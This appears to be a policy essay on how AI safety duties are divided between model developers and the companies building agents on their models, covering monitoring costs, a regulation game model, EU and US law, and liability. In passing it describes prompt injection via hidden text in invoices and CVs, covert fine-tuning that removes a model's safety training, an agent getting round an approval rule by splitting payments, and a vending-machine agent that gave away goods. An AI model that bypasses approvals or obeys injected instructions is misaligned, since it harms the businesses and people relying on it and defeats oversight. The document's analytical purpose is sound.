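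Anthropic's real-time classifiers once increased the computing cost of running a model by 23%. The company reduced this to about 1% by running the expensive check only on traffic that a lighter one had flagged, much as OpenAI did in ChatGPT agent. If the retailer's agent used £500 worth of model time a day, the classifiers' daily cost would fall from £115 to about £5. A ten-person company probably could not build such a system itself, but it could buy a service from a company that has.

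Checking the alerts is likely to cost the most. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 daily runs are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would catch nine harmful runs, miss one, and flag about 100 harmless ones. The clerks would get about 109 alerts, of which only nine, or about one in twelve, would be real. Checking them all would take a clerk more than a working day.

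The result depends heavily on how common harmful runs are and how often the monitor raises a false alarm. In each row below, the monitor catches 90% of harmful runs.

| Harmful runs a day | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 109 | 9 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| 1 | 1% | 101 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
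| 1 | 0.1% | 11 | 0.9 | 8% |

With one harmful run a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a clerk would check more than a hundred alerts for each real one. Most people would soon approve them without looking. Cybersecurity teams already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of people who work in security operations centres experience burnout.

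They recommend that companies monitor risky agents more closely than harmless ones, such as an agent that summarises meetings. They also cite the network security practice of recording only a sample of traffic, for example one packet in a thousand. Random sampling would be a poor way to find forged invoices. At that rate, it would cover ten of the retailer's invoices a day, and any given forgery would have a 99.9% chance of being missed. Simple rules that pick out suspicious runs would work better.

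Knowledge of the business can also reduce false alarms. Once a clerk has phoned a supplier and confirmed its new account, the monitor no longer needs to flag every payment to that account. A monitor that the developer hosts would not have a record of the call unless the software company passed it on.

The software company therefore doesn't have to build a monitor, but it can't leave all the monitoring to someone else. OpenAI's classifiers already check Astra's tool use, and HubSpot uses a ready-made protection layer called PurpleLlama in Breeze. The software company can test such a service without knowing how the classifier works, by running its forged invoices through the agent and counting how many the service flags. Someone still has to read the alerts, which is the main reason the objection about cost still applies. That objection is strongest for a small company whose agents do a lot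 of work and rarely cause harm.

### Building a narrower product

A company that can't afford to check 109 alerts a day can sell an agent that needs fewer checks. For instance, the harness could block payments to any account that the retailer has not verified by phone. An ordinary programmer could write this rule without access to the weights or help from a specialist in deception. Breeze has a similar advantage because its agents mostly work within a customer's own databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do outside them.

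Srikumar and Nguyen object that such limits assume failures can be predicted, whereas monitoring is for the failures that nobody predicted. They are right about the rule on bank accounts, which would not stop a real supplier from charging twice for the same delivery. Their objection applies less to a cap on total daily payments, which limits the loss whatever the cause. A cap still allows losses below it, so the retailer would need some monitoring, but it could tolerate more small mistakes.

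Limits also make the product less useful. A clerk has to phone each new supplier, and a low cap may delay legitimate payments at the end of the month. This seems acceptable for an invoice agent. Limits would be a much bigger drawback for an agent whose main attraction is that it can work across a customer's email, files and bank account without asking. A small company selling such an agent cannot solve its problem by removing the permissions, and would have to pay for monitoring or start with customers who can monitor it themselves.

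## Would duties on application builders make model developers do less?

A duty on the software company might leave the invoice agent less safe, even if the company can afford it, because the model's developer could respond by doing less safety work. Researcher Benjamin Laufer's essay *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in Fast Company Middle East, compares this to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their checks, since the restaurants have to find the bad ingredients anyway.

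*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in PNAS in July 2026) puts this argument into mathematical form and shows that a weak safety rule for builders alone can make a product less safe than no rule. The result is about a hypothetical market, so its relevance depends on how well the assumptions fit real developers and builders.

### Two firms and a regulator

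The paper describes a game between a developer, which makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it to one field. The specialist corresponds to the application builder. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both.
2. The developer invests in the model's performance and safety, or stays out of the market.
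3. The builder adds to the performance and safety it has received, or stays out.
4. The product earns revenue, which rises with its final performance and safety. The developer gets a fixed share and the builder gets the rest.

Each firm's payoff is its share of the revenue minus the cost of what it added. Costs are quadratic, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much. If either firm stays out, both get nothing.

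The builder's minimum safety standard applies to the finished product, so the developer's safety measures count toward it. If the developer does less, the builder has to make up the difference.

### A worked example

The following illustration simplifies the paper's own example by leaving out performance. Revenue equals the product's final safety, the firms split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. If the developer adds *d* and the builder adds *b*, the payoffs are:

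- Developer: (*d* + *b*)/2 − *d*²
- Builder: (*d* + *b*)/2 − *b*²

With no rule, each firm adds safety until adding a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each firm stops at 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator makes the builder responsible for a final safety of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The developer knows that if it adds nothing, the builder will add the full 0.4, because earning 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 is still better than leaving the market. The developer would then earn 0.2 while spending nothing on safety, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it adds nothing. The builder's contribution rises by 0.15, but the developer's falls by 0.25, so final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

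If the developer has to provide 0.5 units of safety and the finished product has to reach 1.0, each firm adds 0.5 and earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The product is twice as safe as it would be with no rule, and both firms make more money.

The firms could not reach this outcome through promises alone. Once the developer had added 0.5, the builder would do best to add only 0.25, which would give the builder 0.3125 and leave the developer with 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it would not add 0.5. The two floors help because each firm can rely on the other to meet its floor.

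| Rule | Developer adds | Builder adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Builder earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Product must reach 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must provide 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must provide 0.5 and product must reach 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

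A strict floor on the builder alone also brings safety to 1.0, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the builder in the market and takes all the profit. A real builder in that position would probably leave, so the main objection to a strict duty on builders alone is that it could ruin them.

The headline of Yildirim (2026), *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is broader than the result of the study it reports. Safety falls in this example only if the builder's floor is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A floor on the developer alone never lowers safety in the game.

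But a token duty for the developer is not enough to fix a weak rule. If the developer had to provide 0.1 and the product had to reach 0.45, the developer would provide exactly 0.1 and safety would still fall to 0.45.

The effect doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs, some weak floor on the builder will backfire whenever both firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. This holds even if safety work makes performance more expensive, up to a limit. The proof that floors on both firms can benefit everyone also requires that safety work and performance work not lower each other's costs too much.

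Letting the firms renegotiate how they split the revenue once they know the rule does not help either. In simulations of 49,686 games with different splits and floors, some rules backfired under all three ways tried for choosing the split.

### Can the builder replace what the developer leaves out?

In the game, safety is a single number that both firms add to, so a unit from the builder counts as much as a unit from the developer. This describes some release measures fairly well. In OpenAI's test of unauthorised transactions, instructions about when to ask the user helped almost as much as a better model. If every builder had to write such instructions, OpenAI would have somewhat less reason to train the next model to behave well without them.

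Other measures have no equivalent that a builder could supply. The table shows what the software company could do if the developer dropped or reduced each measure.

| Developer's measure | Could the software company make up for it? |
| --- | --- |
| Training the model to resist hidden instructions | Partly, by limiting what the agent can send or pay |
| Training the model to ask before acting | Largely, with instructions and approval rules |
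| Monitoring use of the model | Partly, but it would miss attacks spread over other companies' customers |
| Training the model to refuse to help with weapons | Only within its own product |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No, because it gets the model with safeguards on |
| Telling builders about known weaknesses | No, though its own tests might find some of them |

PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* gives third-party safety audits as an example of what developers might cut. A builder could not replace an audit of the model because it could not give auditors the access they need. If customers care about the audit, dropping it would cost the developer revenue that the builder couldn't win back. If customers don't care, the developer could save the money by dropping the audit even without a duty on builders. Either way, the duty gives the developer little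 reason to drop the audit.

Laufer's own essay fits poorly with the single number. In its example of software that summarises doctors' notes, the developer makes choices about training, general tests, safeguards and documentation, while the software company handles clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. Laufer acknowledges that the software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the model, and that the developer cannot anticipate every clinical use. Much of each firm's work is therefore not a substitute for the other's.

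Work by one firm can also make the other's more valuable. For example, forged-invoice tests are cheaper and better if the developer has disclosed which kinds of forgery fool the model. A software company with a legal duty to run these tests would have a reason to ask for that information, and a developer that refused might lose the customer. A duty on builders could therefore lead the developer to do more.

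The free-riding argument is therefore most convincing for ordinary failures that either the model developer or the software company can prevent, such as an agent paying a supplier without approval. It is weak for biological weapons and cyberattacks, because the software company would not do the developer's safety work in any case.

### What the developer would lose

In the game, the developer cares about safety only because a safer product brings in more revenue. The game leaves out several drawbacks of cutting safety and assumes that customers can tell how safe the product is.

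If customers can't tell how safe a product is, neither result may apply. Neither firm would have much reason to pay for safety, so there would be no safety effort for a rule to reduce. Laufer and colleagues point out that backfiring is impossible when the firms would invest only in performance. The gain from floors on both firms would also disappear, because the added safety would bring in no revenue to cover its cost. Few agent makers publish their safety results, so customers often have little information, but they can see some failures themselves. A retailer will soon notice if its agent pays invoices twice, but may not know that the agent follows hidden instructions until someone exploits it.

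Liability would give the model developer another reason to keep up its safety efforts. If a court could make the developer pay when its model obeys a fraudster's email, the builder's duty would not remove that risk, but a contract might. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that the terms of service could require one party to cover the other's liability. A developer with more bargaining power than its customers could use such a clause to pass the cost to the builder, and would again have a reason to do less.

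Reputation also gives developers a reason to take precautions, especially against severe risks. OpenAI delayed Astra because of its cyber abilities and the Hugging Face break-in, and a rule for companies building invoice agents would hardly have led it to release the model sooner. Developers also sell their own agents. OpenAI is both the model developer and the application builder for Codex, so it can't pass the safety work to another company.

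A developer usually sells one model to many companies, most of which might not face the rule. Suppose the worked example had many equally small builders instead of one, with the same total revenue. If some of them must reach 0.4 and the rest have no floor, the developer cuts its contribution only when more than 80% of the builders face the rule. Otherwise it would lose too much on the others. A floor closer to 0.5 would lower that threshold, but the developer would also cut less. So a duty on payment agents alone is less likely to change a developer's behaviour than a duty on every product built on its model. A developer could still withdraw help that only payment agents use.

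The paper also models only one developer, so the builder cannot switch. With the 0.4 floor, the builder earns 0.04 if the developer adds nothing, but it would earn 0.1875 with a rival developer that still added 0.25. A developer that free-rides could therefore lose builders to competitors, provided that builders can compare models and switch cheaply.

Competition can also work against safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* describes another theoretical paper, in which several developers race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. As more firms join, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. This suggests that competition alone can't be relied on to keep developers careful, though the paper isn't about application builders.

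The regulator in the game can measure final safety exactly, and strict penalties make every firm comply. A real regulator would more likely check whether the software company had run a test and kept the records. If the company did the paperwork but added only its usual 0.25 of safety, a developer that had contributed nothing would earn 0.125, less than it would have earned by carrying on as before. A developer that expects poor enforcement therefore has less reason to free-ride. But a developer that wrongly expects good enforcement could contribute nothing and leave the product's safety at 0.25, half the level with no rule.

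Laufer's essay presents the game as an account of one mechanism, not as a measure of any existing law. The game is a good reason to ask how developers will respond before placing a duty on builders, but it doesn't show how large their response would be. For a duty as narrow as the forged-invoice test, the response would probably be small.

### Builders that make the model more dangerous

The game also assumes that the builder can only add to the safety of the model it receives, but in practice a builder can also reduce it. Williams and colleagues examine this problem for "downstream developers", meaning anyone who modifies a model that someone else developed. Modification includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and building a harness around the model. The software company is therefore a downstream developer, but a retailer that uses the agent without modifying it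 is not.

A modification can damage the developer's safeguards. Studies cited in the paper found that fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safety training while leaving most of its abilities intact. In one, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions. Another found that safeguards could also be weakened by accident, through training on common, harmless datasets. If the software company fine-tuned its model on old invoices to read them better, the model might also become more willing to help with requests it would otherwise refuse.

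A modification can also make a model more capable. According to research that Williams and colleagues cite, most of the techniques studied improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These results come from older models. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases of downstream developers causing concrete harm. They suggest this may be because harm is hard to trace to a modification.

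The paper compares three approaches:

- **Regulate downstream developers directly.** A regulator could then act against a company that had made a model more dangerous. But the company may not know enough about the model to find the risk, or have enough access to fix it.
- **Make the original developer deal with the risk.** It could test how modifications affect the model, vet customers, restrict fine-tuning or leave a safety margin for changes that customers are likely to make. But it cannot foresee every modification, and it might respond by banning useful ones or by watching its customers too closely. Many of these measures would be impractical for open-weight models.
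- **Rely on existing liability law or voluntary guidance.** This avoids new regulation, but victims may struggle to prove that a developer was careless, and companies can ignore guidance.

The main drawback of regulating downstream developers directly is that there are so many of them. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. Small companies would bear a disproportionate burden. Some might leave the market, and others might break the rules and hope nobody checks. The quality of the safety work could also fall. In the preprint of their paper, Williams and colleagues expect that a regulator with more companies to supervise would have less time for each, and that there may be too few experts to help them all.

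They recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and making the original developers legally responsible for considering how customers might modify their models. Regulators should meanwhile watch for harm from modified models. If there is enough of it, some downstream developers should have duties too. These duties would apply only to companies that have modified a regulated model and have either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or have another reason to think the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such a company would have to register with the authorities and show that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or had taken measures to reduce it.

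This order of steps avoids the weak rule that backfires in the game, because the developer has duties before its customers do. It would also exempt most makers of invoice agents, since a harness that looks up order numbers and drafts payments rarely creates the kind of unacceptable risk the paper covers. That exemption is sensible in a rule about dangerous models, but it leaves open whether the software company should have to test for forged invoices, which are a risk of the product even if the company hasn't changed the model or its safeguards.

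The proposal is weak when a company damages the safeguards by accident. A software company that fine-tunes a model and never tests it again may not know that it has become less safe, and may have no reason to suspect it. The company could then avoid the duties by not testing. The paper also suggests that developers monitor whether fine-tuning has compromised a model's safeguards and withdraw access if it has, which would help here. When the fine-tuned model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can automatically repeat some of its release tests. When the software company runs an open-weight model itself, only the company can do this.

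## What does the law ask of each party now?

Under EU law, the duties attached to an agent depend mainly on what it is used for. Suppose the software company behind the invoice agent also sells the retailer a screening agent, which reads job applications and ranks the candidates for a recruiter. Both agents run on the same frontier model in much the same harness. The EU AI Act will require testing, documentation and monitoring similar to a developer's release measures for the screening agent, but it requires almost nothing of the kind for the invoice agent.

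### The developer's duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. When different companies supply the model and the system, both companies can have duties, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to the companies that build on the model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

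Developers have heavier duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 55, they must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A Code of Practice sets out how to do this. Developers that follow it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that developers must also test the model as part of an agent, with tools and scaffolding, and that independent evaluators play a key role. If the risk is unacceptable after allowing for a safety margin, the developer must restrict the model or withhold it.

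The Code is voluntary. Developers can rely on an approved code to show that they comply, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, states in a recital that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Such a presumption would mean that regulators assume a developer complies unless there is evidence otherwise. Gardhouse and colleagues write, in contrast, that following the Code does give a developer this presumption.

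EU law leads developers to test frontier models as agents, but the tests are for large-scale harm. An agent paying a forged invoice is not a systemic risk, so a developer could comply fully without testing for that failure.

The developer must also give builders enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, though it may protect its trade secrets. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and the technical means of integrating it, but not its failure rates. Gardhouse and colleagues think a developer could report good performance on a broad range of tasks and add only general caveats, and that builders have few ways to demand more. If the software company asked how often the model pays the same invoice twice in different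 currencies, the developer could probably decline to answer.

### Which agents are high-risk?

Most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to "high-risk" ones. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose falls within one of eight areas listed in Annex III. The list includes employment, which covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, but it does not include paying suppliers.

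In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk (*Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems*). Under the draft, the retailer's screening agent would remain high-risk even if a recruiter made the final decision. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* explains that human involvement does not affect the classification, because it does not change what the system is for.

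The software company also could not split the product into one agent that gathers facts about applicants and another that ranks them, then treat only the second as high-risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), systems whose outputs feed into the same decision count as one system.

A general office agent is harder to classify because a customer could use it for invoices one day and job applications the next. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the draft treats such a system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including the instructions and the contract. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. But Wilson Sonsini notes that foreseeable misuse does not by itself make a use part of the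 intended purpose. If a builder consistently excludes hiring, its agent should therefore not be classified as high-risk on the basis of that use, even if the builder suspects that some customers will ignore the exclusion.

The Act also exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. An agent that only converts applications into a common format might qualify, but its provider would have to document why and register the system. An agent that ranks people would not qualify, because the Act always treats systems that profile individuals in these areas as high-risk.

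### What the screening agent will need

Before it sells the screening agent, the software company will have to set up a risk management system under Article 9 and test the agent against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. For example, it could set a limit on how far apart the agent may rank two applications that differ only in the applicant's age, then test the agent on pairs of such applications.

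Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the company must state the agent's accuracy in the instructions for use. An applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the agent to rank them first. The company would need to show that the agent can cope with such attacks, much as it would test an invoice agent with hidden instructions.

The company must also design the agent to allow human oversight, monitor its performance after the sale, and report serious incidents. These duties adapt the developer's measures to the product. The company checks its own compliance, because only biometric systems in Annex III can require an outside assessor.

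The European Parliament and Council let small companies use a simplified form for technical documentation and a quality management system in proportion to their size. A company of ten people can therefore write shorter documents, but its agent must still provide the same level of protection.

As the deploying organisation, the retailer must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the agent, monitor its operation and keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must also tell workers and applicants about the system. If it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use, as Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) sets out. This duty would apply if the retailer's recruiters noticed that the agent was rejecting everyone over 50.

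The table compares what the Act requires for the model and for the two agents.

| Measure | Frontier model with systemic risk | Screening agent, from December 2027 | Invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests before release | Yes, for systemic risks | Yes, for its intended purpose | No |
| Outside testing | Expected under the Code | No, the builder assesses itself | No |
| Staged release | One option under the Code | No | No |
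| Monitoring in use | Yes | Yes, by builder and deploying organisation | No |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stopping when the risk is too high | Yes, under the Code | Yes | No specific duty |

### What the invoice agent needs

For the invoice agent, the software company and the retailer must support their staff's AI literacy, but since the July amendment they do not have to guarantee any particular level. If the agent writes to suppliers, the people who receive its messages must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act does not require the forged-invoice test, a trial without payment rights or a trajectory monitor.

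A small addition could make the same agent high-risk. If the software company added a feature that scored the retailer's clerks on how well they handled alerts, the product would be evaluating workers, which is another use listed under employment.

Other EU laws fill part of the gap. Data protection law requires appropriate security for any personal data in the invoices. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many software products to assess cybersecurity risks and deal with vulnerabilities. The Act could cover prompt injection in an invoice agent that the retailer installs, but it may not cover a service that runs entirely on the software company's servers.

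Data protection law already requires something like a release measure for the screening agent. The retailer must normally assess the agent's impact on applicants before using it, and applicants generally have a right not to be rejected by a machine alone.

### The dates

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation has delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 in the areas listed in Annex III, including employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports, and entered into force three days later. The European Parliament and Council cited the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as reasons for the delay.

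Products already on sale also get a grace period. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The software company could launch its screening agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties for a while. But it might have to change the agent before long, because developers withdraw old models. Switching to a new model that ranks applicants differently looks like a significant change, though the regulation doesn't settle that.

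### When a customer becomes the provider

Suppose the retailer's personnel department gives the invoice agent a folder of job applications and asks for the best 20. Under Article 25, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider, so the retailer would then have the builder's duties, including the tests. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

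Under the July amendment, the software company, as the original provider, would have to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the retailer targeted access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Any careful maker of invoice software will include this restriction in its terms, so the retailer would probably have to do without this help.

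Another part of Article 25 is more useful to a company that sets out to build a screening agent. It requires the company and its suppliers, including the model's developer, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Since the amendment, a breach of either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

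This partly answers the objection that builders don't know enough about the model, but only for high-risk systems. A developer with thousands of customers is also likely to offer them all the same agreement, and a ten-person company will have little power to negotiate a better one.

A company that fine-tunes a model could become the provider of a new model and take on the developer's duties. CMS notes that Commission guidance from July 2025 limits this to certain modifications. As a rule of thumb, the modification has to use more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Training a model on old invoices would fall far below that threshold. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected very few companies to become providers this way.

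Which regulator supervises an agent also depends on who developed the underlying model. Under the amended Act, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. The AI Office would therefore generally supervise OpenAI's own agents, while a national authority would supervise the software company's screening agent, even if it ran on the same OpenAI model.

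### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is poorly suited to agents even where it applies in full. The Act rests on the assumption that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a well-defined role. But an agent may gain new tools and interact with new people every week.

In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its success in one office was a poor guide to how it would do in another, which is a problem for a law that relies heavily on checks before sale.

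Their objection to Article 15 is that accuracy requires a right answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may not be one. The same is true of the screening agent, because two good recruiters can disagree about the best candidate. But there is usually a right answer to whether the retailer owes a supplier £24,000. The accuracy requirement would therefore suit the invoice agent better than the screening agent, but of the two, the Act covers only the screening agent.

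Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's treatment of robustness narrow because it concentrates on technical faults and remedies such as backup systems. An agent that gets around an approval rule by splitting a payment has not broken down, so a backup would not help. Article 9 is more relevant because it requires risk management throughout the system's life. But it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, and they think this leaves out harm from interactions that the provider did not foresee. That seems too pessimistic for repeated failures, because after the first incident the provider can foresee the next one and has to deal with it.

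Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that deploying organisations have such light duties, since these organisations choose an agent's tools and permissions. They count only logging and monitoring as relevant to performance, which slightly understates Article 26, because it also requires competent oversight and suspension when a risk appears. But they are right about permissions. Unless the software company's instructions require it, Article 26 does not make the retailer start the agent with few permissions and add more as evidence comes in.

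For most business agents, however, whether the Act applies matters more than how well its rules suit agents. Even if lawmakers rewrote Article 15 to suit agents perfectly, it would still not apply to one that pays invoices.

### American law

The United States has no general federal statute that requires safety tests before a company releases an AI model or agent. Some states have passed laws on frontier AI, but these apply only to model developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest of them must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers, and Illinois's SB 315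 also covers only frontier developers. A software company that uses a model through an API does no training on that scale, so it has no duties under these measures.

Hiring laws go further. New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. If the retailer hired in the city and relied heavily enough on the screening agent's rankings, it would need this audit before using the agent. The audit covers bias by sex, race and ethnicity, so an agent could pass it and still follow instructions hidden in a CV.

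Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that placed duties on both developers and users of AI for important decisions such as hiring. The legislature has since postponed the law and reconsidered its terms, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to companies' current duties there.

California's AB 316 applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, including the retailer and the software company. They cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but they can still dispute that their conduct caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable. The law does not require any tests.

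The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. The accord that the White House and six technology companies signed in September 2026 concerns the companies' own controls and is not legally enforceable. In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance on preparing for incidents in the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, but it "may also apply to deployers", as quoted in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

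That article is an opinion piece by an executive at Mitiga, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, but its criticisms are specific. The guidance treats an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so the action doesn't count as a loss-of-control incident. Yet the retailer has more reason to fear prompt injection than an agent that disobeys its instructions on its own. The guidance also recommends monitoring the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, but leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts, such as the login the invoice agent would use to make payments.

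The article also shows why records matter to outsiders. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach of three companies. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so the evidence can disappear before anyone knows to look for it. The EU's six-month minimum would have been long enough in both cases, but it applies only to logs from high-risk systems. NIST plans to cover agentic systems in later work.

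### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's government has more directly addressed companies that deploy agents. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and permissions, name the people accountable for it, test it before deployment, introduce it gradually and monitor it in use. The framework covers agents a company builds itself and those it buys.

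This closely resembles the developer's release measures adapted for a product, and it has no exception for invoices. But the framework is voluntary, so the software company could ignore it without breaking the law. Before signing a contract, though, a retailer could ask whether the company had followed it.

### Who pays when the agent is wrong?

Suppose the invoice agent sends £24,000 to a fraudster posing as a supplier. The retailer will usually still owe the real supplier, so it bears the loss unless it can recover the money from someone else.

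The position is similar when an agent buys something its owner did not want. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law under which the user of an automated contracting system is responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. A model law takes effect only where a country adopts it, but the rule is sensible because the seller usually cannot know what the agent's owner intended.

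The retailer might sue the software company for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Reed and colleagues explain that responsibility for human agents and machines depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took. They warn that an autonomous system's errors may be unforeseeable. However, a forged invoice is among the most foreseeable risks for a payment agent. The software company would have a better defence if the failure came from an unexpected interaction between the model and another company's tool.

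In many common-law countries, courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship, so even a careless builder may not have to pay. The retailer would probably do better to rely on its contract.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes it easier to claim for some kinds of harm. It covers software, including AI, and does not require the injured person to prove that anyone was careless. The maker of a finished product is liable for its defects, and the maker of a defective component is liable too. A model inside an agent would probably count as a component, so if the model was defective, a victim could claim the full amount from either the company that built the agent or the model's developer. Courts must presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory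 safety rules designed to prevent the harm in question, so a breach of the AI Act's requirements could also help a victim's claim.

But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. If a home assistant agent permanently deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim. The retailer would have no claim for its £24,000, and an applicant would have no claim for discrimination.

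Applicants have to use discrimination law instead, which may apply to the builder as well as the employer. In 2024, a US federal court in *Mobley v. Workday* allowed a rejected applicant to pursue claims against a company that makes screening software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers. The ruling came early in the case, and the court had not decided whether the software discriminated.

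Contracts largely determine how the companies share a loss. Suppose the model developer's terms cap its liability to the software company at one year's fees. If the retailer's agent used £500 of model time a day, those fees would be about £182,500, and the developer would owe no more than that even if a flaw in its model had let a fraudster take £1 million. The software company could have to cover the rest, unless its own contract with the retailer had a similar cap. Williams and colleagues note that some developers also disclaim liability for modifications that other companies make to their models.

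Such terms bind only the parties that agree to them, so the real supplier can still demand payment from the retailer. Companies also cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person under the EU directive.

### Developers' usage policies

Model developers also write rules for the companies that build on their models. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review. A company that built its screening agent on an OpenAI model therefore needed a human reviewer more than two years before the AI Act's rules on human oversight take effect.

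Anthropic's policy has similar requirements for high-risk uses, but in 2025 the company clarified that they apply when the model's output goes to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. They might not cover a screening tool that only recruiters see. Neither policy requires a maker of payment software to test for forged invoices.

A developer can enforce its policy quickly by cutting off a customer's access without going to court. Finding a breach is harder. The developer may see the screening agent's ranking pass through its API, but it cannot see whether a recruiter read the applications before the retailer sent out the rejections. The applicants usually cannot enforce the policy themselves because they have no contract with the developer.

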